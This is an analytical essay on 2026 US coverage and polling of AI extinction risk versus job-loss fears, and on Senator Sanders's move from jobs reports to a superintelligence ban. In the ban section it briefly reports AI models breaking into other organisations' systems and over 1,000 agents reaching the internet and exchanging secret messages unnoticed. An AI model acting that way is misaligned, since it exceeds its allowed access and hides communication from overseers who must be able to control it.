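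Trump's allies instead argued that non-profit groups concerned with AI risk had planned it all to win favourable regulation. Such groups did promote Coxon's statements, and he had asked people in that community for advice. He says the decision to leave was his own and that nobody could manufacture such a response. Promotion probably helped, but it can't be the main reason for the coverage, since people in the same circles had promoted earlier warnings for years without getting them to the top of the evening news.

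These causes arrived within days of each other, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. The rise in attention is well documented. Page views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold to a record, and Soares' publisher told him he had sold more books on the Wednesday than in a normal week.

### "Stealing all the attention"

Critics had said in 2023 that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, and the complaint returned within a week of Coxon's resignation. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), the Intercept columnist Natasha Lennard argues that existential risk is a convenient subject for executives who don't want to discuss what their products already do. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to AI was growing across party lines. Her examples are local campaigns against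 data centres, bans on AI in classrooms, and the use of AI in war.

One of her examples offers a rough check. In October, after weeks of extinction stories, about two thirds of Americans still opposed building new data centres, according to a poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos. Opposition might have been higher without the warnings, but it had plainly not gone away.

In TechRadar's *Forget AI ending humanity* (2026), Lance Ulanoff writes that the extinction story has "monopolized public discourse" and that people may be ignoring more ordinary worries as a result, specifically about jobs. He accepts that extinction is a fair question and thinks the Hugging Face incident should lead to outside oversight of AI companies, but he worries that slower changes are getting little notice. His example is that workers whose tasks AI can partly do are losing the power to ask for raises,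 even where nobody has lost a job.

The best-known version came from Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor who studies how people use AI at work. Mills (2026) interviewed him on 2 November, nearly eight weeks after the resignation, for the Axios article *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. Mollick said people should obviously worry about an apocalypse, but a public convinced AI will kill everyone won't be able to talk about anything else. He wanted a debate on how to get companies to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them.

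Unlike Lennard's subjects, that debate has a deadline. If firms are now deciding how to reorganise around AI, rules that encourage them to keep people will do more good this year than after the firms have finished. But someone who believes Hubinger's estimate can make an even stronger argument for acting soon on extinction. Mollick's argument works best against coverage that raises alarm without offering anything to do about it.

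Asked what journalists were missing, he also said they rarely report what happens inside companies or talk to workers and managers: "It's all tech people talk." This habit predates the extinction headlines. The Swiss study of newspapers from 2020 to 2022 had already found business figures and scientists among the most frequent voices in AI stories.

### The case against the networks from the right

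Conservative critics wanted less alarm rather than more coverage of jobs. Bonilla writes for NewsBusters, a site run by the Media Research Center, which campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the news. He accused the "Elitist Media" of a campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the companies they are meant to restrain. The Fox News column criticized the networks for reporting "Forecasts, not facts" and compared Muir's delivery to a disaster film.

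On Fox programmes, Sean Hannity, Jesse Watters and Laura Ingraham compared the warnings to alarm about climate change and Covid. The National Memo, a liberal site, replied that scientists' warnings about warming have come true. Even if those earlier warnings had been wrong, that would be little evidence against the warnings about AI, because the danger from AI depends on what AI systems can do.

The columnist whom Formosa Deportiva translated took a more measured view. He didn't think most outlets had joined the pessimists, but he thought the volume of stories created a sense of crisis. He also asked how reporters who cover everything from politics to war are supposed to judge the danger if AI experts can't agree on it.

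Left and right were both suspicious of the AI industry's motives. Lennard noted that the people who profit from AI are likely to also profit from spending on AI safety. The investor David Sacks, who chairs Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission to slow down, or that their reasons were purely altruistic.

NewsBusters' writers look for bias, so they have a reason to quote the most excited broadcasts. But they also watch all three networks, and Bonilla's account is useful because he compares coverage. He thought CBS had covered the same story with more nuance and let viewers make up their own minds.

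### Did job stories become rarer?

Nobody who complained in September or November gave a count of stories, and no published tally of AI news by subject has been found for these weeks. Jobs very likely made up a smaller share of AI stories in mid-September because there were so many about extinction. It is unknown whether outlets also published fewer stories about jobs, and there are reasons to expect either answer.

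An evening newscast has a fixed length, so three minutes on Coxon left three minutes less for other news. That could have been a report about a storm or a vote in Congress, since most newscasts would not have included a story about AI and jobs that night. Websites don't have this limit and can add an article without removing another.

Some journalists used extinction to introduce stories about work. Ulanoff's headline begins with the end of humanity, but the article reports new Gallup figures on college graduates who fear for their jobs. Axios interviewed Mollick, who had a new book about AI to promote, and used his view of the doom headlines to frame what he says about work. Researchers who count only extinction stories would probably include both articles, and so mistake complaints about crowding out for examples of it.

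Employers rarely blamed job cuts on AI that summer, so reporters had fewer AI layoffs to write about even before Coxon resigned. That could also explain any fall in job-loss stories.

A researcher could separate these explanations by comparing news coverage of two US employment reports. The government normally publishes them on the first Friday of the month, which puts one just before the resignation and the next in early October. Outlets had to write about both. If far fewer of the October stories discussed AI, and the job market had changed little in between, extinction coverage would be a plausible cause of the drop.

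In early December, the outplacement firm Challenger reported that job cuts blamed on AI were rising again, which gave reporters a new reason to cover job losses.

### Did the public become more afraid?

Polls taken after 8 September found widespread worry about extinction, and many news stories attributed that worry to the warnings. Showing such an effect requires comparing polls from before and after the warnings that asked the same question in the same words.

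Few questions meet that standard. The closest in time is a Reuters/Ipsos question on whether AI is having a negative impact on society. The share who said so rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in a poll that ended on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. That was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March, but the September poll had only 1,277 respondents. If the August sample was about as large, a difference of up to four points could easily be due to chance.

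Reuters/Ipsos also has the best repeated question on extinction. In August 2025, 58 percent of adults said AI could risk the future of humankind, Quartz reported. In early October 2026, 62 percent of voters saw such a risk. The groups differ because many adults don't vote, so the four-point difference may have nothing to do with the news.

The share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives slipped from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

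| Repeated question | Earlier reading | September or October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI has a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
| AI could risk humankind's future (Reuters/Ipsos) | 58% of adults (August 2025) | 62% of voters |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45% (2023) | 44% |

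The only large change in the table is among liberals. Because the figures are three years apart, it isn't possible to tell whether Coxon caused that change, or whether Trump is the reason conservatives didn't move. Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried in 2023, so the partisan division on extinction is recent.

This suggests that September changed what people paid attention to much more than what they believed. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 percent of respondents said they had followed the news about the slowdown calls, yet answers to repeated questions barely changed. Attention to Covid and climate change also shifted far more than worry about them did. The questions may also be too blunt to register a change. Someone who already thought in 2025 that AI could endanger humanity had no stronger answer to give in 2026, even if she had become much more worried.

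Some pollsters did find rising concern. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov survey from 18 to 21 September. The question was about AI's risks in general, which could include job loss.

### What happened to fear for jobs

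If extinction stories crowd out concern about jobs, that concern should have fallen in the autumn. The available polls can't show whether it did, because no pollster seems to have asked the same question about jobs shortly before and after the resignation. They do show that fear for jobs was high and mostly rising beforehand.

In June 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent in 2024. Every older age group also became more pessimistic, though by less (Pew Research Center, 2026). Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70 percent of Americans expected fewer job opportunities. Ulanoff reports that the share of graduates telling Gallup they fear technology will make their own jobs obsolete rose from 25 to 29 percent in a year, after rising from 8 to 20 percent between 2021 and 2023.

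In a CBS News/YouGov poll in May, most younger and most older Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs (CBS News, 2026). A second CBS News/YouGov poll, taken September 16–18, still found wide concern that AI would take jobs, which CBS described as long-standing. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in early October, 84 percent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. The September and October polls are some evidence that concern about job loss had not collapsed.

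Pew's broadest question about AI is whether its growing use in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. This question will be a better test of the warnings' effect on opinion when the centre repeats it. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned in June 2026, against 50 percent a year earlier. Both surveys came before the warnings, so they give next year's result a firm baseline.

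### How the question changes the gap

Depending on the poll, Americans are far more worried about jobs than about extinction, somewhat more worried, or about equally concerned with both.

In an October poll by ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos, 65 percent of respondents saw a "high risk" that AI's growth would eliminate many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk that it would cause human extinction. Even more, 73 percent, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems. The figures come from ABC's report, which The Pulse of NH republished as *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

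In its poll of 24 to 28 September, AP-NORC instead asked adults what the government should treat as important. About 8 in 10 said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News.

| Poll | What people had to say | Jobs | Humanity | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
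| Reuters/Ipsos, August 2025 | Too many will lose jobs; AI could risk humankind's future | 71% | 58% | 13 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 (voters) | A threat to workers; a risk to humankind's future | 84% | 62% | 22 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | A high risk of many lost jobs; of extinction | 65% | 33% | 32 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Important for government: protect workers; keep human control | about 80% | about 80% | about 0 |

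Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI will destroy many jobs and a 5 percent chance that it will kill everyone. She says yes to both if asked whether AI *could* do these things, but if asked whether there is a *high risk*, she says yes for jobs and probably no for extinction. The stricter wording changes her answer only on the less likely danger, so the gap between the two answers grows even though her opinions are the same.

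"High risk" is also ambiguous, since some people use it to mean a likely event and others a terrible one. Hoes and Gilardi encountered this problem in their Zurich experiments and eventually asked about likelihood and impact separately, which none of these polls did.

For the Politico poll, the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults between 13 and 15 September how likely AI was to destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it almost certain, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A headline writer could truthfully say that 63 percent of Americans see at least a moderate risk, that 37 percent see at least a significant one, or that 17 percent think extinction is almost certain. The 37 percent figure is close to ABC's 33 percent for "high risk", which suggests that the two polls measured roughly the same opinion.

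Public First also asked more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries the same question. According to a Ukrainian summary, Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent of people in every country chose one of the three more worried answers. On average, 12 percent thought the destruction of humanity was almost certain, so Americans were more fatalistic than most. Depending on the country, about 45 to 51 percent supported pausing the development of more powerful AI.

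A question about people's top concern would give a different result again. It allows only one answer, so people who put jobs first wouldn't be counted as worried about extinction, however frightened of it they are. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that losing jobs, including his own, was his number one concern with AI. A top-concern poll would record only that answer, but he went on to talk about *The Terminator* and said he couldn't do anything to control where AI was heading.

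The wording on jobs matters as much. Roughly 70 percent expected fewer jobs in the country, but 53 percent feared that AI would put someone in their own household out of work, as CNA's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reported in June. In the Gallup survey, 29 percent of graduates feared that their own job would become obsolete. It would be misleading to use that 29 percent and ABC's 33 percent to show that extinction is the bigger fear, because the comparison mixes graduates with all adults and a personal danger with a general one. But extinction can't be divided into a personal and a general danger, and pollsters who compare it with job losses across the country have chosen the job question that gets the highest percentage.

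The AP-NORC result measures priorities, so it doesn't necessarily show that the two fears are equally strong. People can think it vital to guard against something unlikely, as they do when they insure a house against fire. The phrase "under human control" is also much milder than "human extinction", and covers a chatbot that ignores instructions as well as a machine that kills everyone.

### Gloomy about jobs, gloomy about AI

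The AP-NORC figures do show that the concerns live together in the same heads. If about 80 percent of people give high importance to human control and about 80 percent to protecting workers, then at least 60 percent must have said so of both. By the same arithmetic, at least 46 percent of voters in the October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw both a threat to workers and a risk to humankind. (ABC's 65 and 33 percent add up to less than 100, so they don't by themselves prove any overlap.)

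CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a poll in which people who think AI will soon take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other respects than those who don't. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use it to harm others.

If a simple version of the crowding-out hypothesis were right, people preoccupied with their jobs would have less worry left for everything else. CBS found the reverse, which supporters of the audience hypothesis could reasonably cite. But the finding doesn't show that fear for jobs came first or caused the other worries. A person might become convinced that AI is dangerous and conclude that it will also take jobs. Or something else could cause both opinions, such as distrust of technology companies or a belief that AI is improving very fast.

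An invented population of 200 shows how distrust alone could produce the pattern. Half of them distrust technology companies. Distrustful people are more likely to expect job losses and more likely to fear that AI will harm people, but within each group, expecting job losses makes no difference to that fear:

| Invented figures | Expect job losses | Of whom fear harm | Don't expect job losses | Of whom fear harm |
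|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who distrust companies | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 100 who trust companies | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| All 200 | 120 | 56 (47%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Persuading one of the trusting people that layoffs are coming would not make her more afraid of AI, even though the bottom row shows that people who expect job losses are much more afraid of it.

CBS noted that views didn't closely follow age or party, which makes age and party less likely to be the hidden cause. Views differed more by party in other polls. In ABC's, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and in June, 61 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans feared that someone in their household would lose a job to AI. Democrats are therefore more likely to hold both fears, whether or not one leads to the other.

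September offered an unusual chance to test the audience hypothesis. A pollster who had asked a few thousand people about AI and jobs in the summer could have polled them again in October. If fear of extinction rose more among those who had feared for jobs than among otherwise similar people who hadn't, after the same weeks of news, that would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than any of these polls provide. The comparison would still need care, because people who worry about jobs may follow AI news more closely and so have seen more of Coxon.

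## Bernie Sanders: from job losses to a ban on superintelligence

No pollster followed the same people to see whether fear for their jobs led to fear of extinction, but Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, publicly moved from the first subject to the second. In 2025 he spoke about AI mainly as a threat to workers. In September 2026 he proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people, because it might escape human control. If the audience hypothesis holds in politics, his concern about jobs should have helped lead him to worry about superintelligence.

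### How Senate staff arrived at 97 million jobs

On 6 October 2025 Sanders released *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the minority staff of the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions. They estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years, and they reached the figure with the help of an OpenAI model:

1. They took a federal database of occupations and found detailed lists of tasks for 774 of them, or 15,638 tasks in all.
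2. They asked GPT-4.1 whether machines could automate each task within ten years: fully, partly, only with a person involved, or not at all.
3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplementary ones.
4. They converted each score into a percentage of employees displaced, multiplied it by the number of people in that occupation in 2023, and added up the results.

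Accountants and auditors came out at 64 percent. There are about 1.55 million of them, so the staff counted 992,214 lost jobs.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the staff did not explain how they turned task scores into a share of workers who would lose their jobs. The Goldman Sachs economists who produced the 300 million figure in 2023 also started from tasks, but they expected AI to replace only 7 percent of US workers. The second step also has problems, because GPT-4.1 has no special knowledge of what machines will do in 2035, and the staff reported no comparison with human experts' judgement.

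Reporters disclosed that the estimate came from ChatGPT. Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) called the report a "ChatGPT-based analysis", and The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* explained that staff had asked the chatbot for predictions. The staff wrote that nobody knows what will happen and that their figure represented one possible future. Sanders left out these caveats when he told the Senate in February 2026 that the report was "well-researched".

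The staff proposed a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and rules giving workers 20 percent of the stock and 45 percent of the board seats at large companies. Some of these measures might slow automation, but none would limit what AI companies can build.

They did not discuss losing control of AI, but they came close when they wrote that software engineers were now creating their replacements, "who in turn could create their own replacements". AI that builds better AI is central to many fears of catastrophe, and Sanders later wanted to outlaw it. In October 2025, they mentioned it only to explain why a factory worker who lost his job could not count on learning to code.

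### A phone call with an expert

Sanders had already raised the loss of human control in July 2025, before the jobs report came out. Most of his interview in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI ‘Doomsday Scenario’ That Worries Top Experts* is about wages, unions and a shorter work week. When the interviewer asked whether he had spoken to experts, he said he had just been on the phone with one of the world's leading ones, whom he didn't name. He then described experts' disagreements over how many jobs AI will destroy and whether people will be able to control it. Gizmodo's editors took their headline from the question of control, although it filled only part of one answer.

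In his later remarks, Sanders again focused on work and attributed the larger fear to an expert. On 18 November he appeared at Georgetown University with Geoffrey Hinton, where they discussed mass unemployment, chatbot companions and robot armies. The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025) quotes him as saying that the struggle over AI is about "who controls it and who benefits from it". Three weeks later, in a speech printed in the Congressional Record (2025), he told the Senate that Hinton thought it only a matter of time before AI became smarter than people. His list of questions began with billionaires and jobs and ended with the threat to human control.

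Sanders called for a slowdown in AI development on CNN at the end of December. The Independent's headline for Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* included Sanders's question about what people will do when they have no jobs. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also mentioned AI surpassing human intelligence.

In February 2026 Sanders went to California to meet people from the AI industry, with a particular focus on workers and the economy, according to VTDigger (2026). He returned with more to say about catastrophic risk. In a speech on 25 February, he said researchers there had told him that AI companies were building the plane while flying it, and he asked how sane it was to create a technology that its makers don't fully understand (Congressional Record, 2026).

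In these speeches and interviews, Sanders credits experts for his fear of losing control of AI, and he never gives job loss as the reason he took up the issue. Jobs may still have played an indirect part, because a senator who investigates AI and employment will talk to people who know about AI, and some of them will want to discuss extinction. That would be a version of the audience hypothesis, but Sanders has not described it that way, and he may have spoken with the unnamed expert for some other reason.

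### Data centres and public ownership

Sanders's first bill to slow AI combined concerns about jobs and catastrophic risk. He and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it on 25 March 2026. It would impose a moratorium on new data centres until Congress had passed laws to make AI safe, share its gains with workers, and protect communities from higher electricity bills and environmental damage. The bill's opening findings, summarised in *Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk both on AI replacing all jobs and on AI as "summoning the demon". They also quote Dario Amodei's forecast about entry-level work and his warning about "almost unimaginable power". The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, presented the bill as a pause for "the safety of humanity".

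In a Senate speech the day before the announcement, Sanders read out the four questions from the 2023 pause letter, including whether we should automate away all the jobs (Congressional Record (2026)). He also cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

Unlike a robot tax, a moratorium would restrict AI development itself, since training larger models takes more computing power. Companies could still train models in the data centres they already have. Building new ones abroad would be harder, because the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack laws to make AI safe and to protect workers and the environment. The bill lets people with different worries support the same measure. That helps win votes, but it carries the danger Anton Leicht described, that Congress will act on the popular grievance and drop the rest. In September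 the House prepared to vote on a bill about data centres that dealt only with their effect on household energy costs.

In June Sanders proposed that the public own half of the stock of the largest AI companies. He said in a speech on 22 June (Congressional Record (2026)) that a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion would pay out 5 percent of its value each year, or about $1,000 per American. A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt ordinary people.

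The commission could in principle refuse to let a company train a dangerous model. But the dividend would give every voter a financial interest in the company's growth, much as Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents an annual cheque, gives them an interest in oil. Sanders did not discuss this conflict. He gave job losses and loss of control about a sentence each and spent most of the speech on who should own AI.

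### The ban on superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, never mentions jobs. Sanders's office instead gave the summer's incidents as the reason for the bill. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents had got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. His office also pointed out that all three companies had once promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced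 faster than their safeguards. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic five days after the announcement, so his warning cannot have prompted the bill.

In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A critic could argue that some models already on sale meet the first definition. That definition was narrower by 23 September, when they unveiled the bill. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

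The bill would halt development of the most advanced systems it would still allow until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. Casar stressed that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves.

The bill would protect many jobs, although the summary doesn't mention them. AI that outperforms people in most domains could also replace most office workers, so a ban would prevent the most extreme job losses Sanders had warned about. The ban would do little for call-centre workers whose employers can already replace them with weaker models.

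### On stage with Steve Bannon

Between the announcement and the unveiling, Sanders spoke to nearly 300 people at the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington on 15 September. The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, organised the forum. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, took the stage directly after him.

Sanders and Bannon agreed that the heads of AI companies have too much power, but they agreed on little else. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders hoped Trump and Xi Jinping would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon wanted to expel Chinese nationals from American laboratories and stop exchanging chips and knowledge with China. He also told the audience, "We're not doomers." Distrust of AI companies can evidently bring people to the same event even if they don't all believe that AI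 may cause extinction.

Senator Elizabeth Warren also backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the forum, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The Republican leadership did not support one. House Speaker Mike Johnson objected that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, and Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that he would "only encourage superintelligence". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, though some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it.

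On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". He still warned that many millions of jobs could disappear, and he cited threats to privacy, children and democracy. But his greatest concern, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*, was what advanced AI may do to "the very future of the human race". He plans to reintroduce the bill in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026).

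### Dangerous or overhyped?

American leftists disagree about whether AI is dangerous or overhyped, and Sanders's position puts him on the side that thinks it is dangerous.

Leftists who call AI overhyped can argue that warnings about superintelligence repeat what AI companies want investors to believe. They can point to Sanders's speeches, where much of the evidence about jobs consists of quotations from Musk, Bill Gates, Amodei and the head of Microsoft's AI division, who all have money or careers in AI. His best-known figure came from an OpenAI model. Natasha Lennard made a similar complaint in the Intercept about AI executives who talk of extinction. On this view, campaigning against a future superintelligence takes up time that Sanders could spend on surveillance, low pay and local data centres.

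In December, Sanders said that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the decency and honesty of the multibillionaires who own the AI companies. That is a good reply to anyone on the left, because assuming that a company's product is harmless also means taking the company's word for it. By then he also had better evidence than executives' forecasts, since the summer's break-ins had happened and had embarrassed the firms responsible. The sceptics still have a case about profits and the speed of job losses. But doubts about a product's commercial value are a poor reason to dismiss the danger, because a product that loses money for its buyers can still be able to hack a hospital.

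David Sirota, a journalist and former Sanders aide, has promoted a message that both people who think chatbots are useless and people who fear extinction could accept. In September he praised a video by Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who said that Silicon Valley investors had financed Trump in return for a free hand on AI. Common Dreams quotes Sirota's summary that "the AI crisis is a crisis of corruption" and reports that he approved of holding AI's owners liable under existing laws. But the two groups could still disagree about how strict the law should be. Lawsuits can punish a company after a data breach but not after an extinction, so people who fear extinction need rules that apply beforehand.

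### What changed his emphasis

The table shows how much space Sanders and his staff gave to each subject. The word counts are approximate.

| Date | Text | Work | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gizmodo interview | Most of it | Part of one answer |
| 6 October 2025 | Staff report | Nearly all of 25 pages | Nothing |
| 8 December 2025 | Senate speech | 270 words | 180 words |
| 25 February 2026 | Senate speech | 880 words | 390 words |
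| 24 March 2026 | Senate speech | 970 words | 400 words |
| 22 June 2026 | Senate speech | About a sentence | About a sentence |
| 3 September 2026 | Announcement of the ban | Nothing | Nearly all of it |
| 2 December 2026 | Senate speech | One of several threats | His "greatest concern" |

Between December and March, Sanders more than doubled the time he spent on loss of control, but the ratio still shifted toward work because he increased his time on that even more. The balance reversed between June and September.

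The news best explains that timing. Sanders's office cited incidents from July and August, and Warren and Van Hollen called for a slowdown within two weeks of his announcement. But the news alone was not enough to win support for a pause, since Trump and Johnson heard about the same incidents and opposed one.

His long opposition to concentrated wealth helps explain why he was receptive. He has criticized Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg throughout, first for replacing workers and later for building machines that nobody can control, so he could warn about a new harm while still blaming the same people. But he had held his views on wealth for decades, so they can't explain why he acted in September 2026 and not a year earlier.

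The evidence that the jobs story prepared Sanders to accept the catastrophic-risk story is weaker. He emphasized job losses first and catastrophic risk later, which fits that explanation, as does the staff report's passage about workers who create their own replacements. But he was already talking about both dangers in July 2025, and he cites experts as the source of the warning about catastrophic risk.

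His record counts against a strong form of the crowding-out hypothesis, because he took up the risk of extinction after a year of speeches about jobs. But Sanders is an obvious case to study because he made that shift. A fairer test would start with every member of Congress who warned about AI and jobs in 2025 and count how many had proposed limits on advanced AI by the end of 2026.

### A bill that counts layoffs

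On 3 December 2025, five days before Sanders asked the Senate whether AI threatened human control of the planet, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act. It would require employers who give notice of large layoffs to estimate what percentage of them is due to AI, according to the summary on congress.wiki. Sanders's staff had asked for similar reporting two months earlier. The bill would also have the government collect data on which jobs AI can do, run prize competitions and forecast the effects on workers. It has not advanced since it was introduced.

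Suppose a bank dismisses 400 people and attributes a quarter of the cuts to AI. Officials would record 100 jobs lost to AI, which would be more informative than the Challenger count, where an employer gives a single reason. But the bank's estimate could be disputed, and like the Challenger count, it would miss cuts in hiring.

The bill would do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. An AI company could file every form on time and still train a model that escapes its test environment. The government's measurements of what AI can do might help a little, if they covered work such as hacking or AI research and security officials read the results. The layoff reports would help less, because employers file them only after deciding to cut jobs, and a model can be dangerous before any employer uses it.
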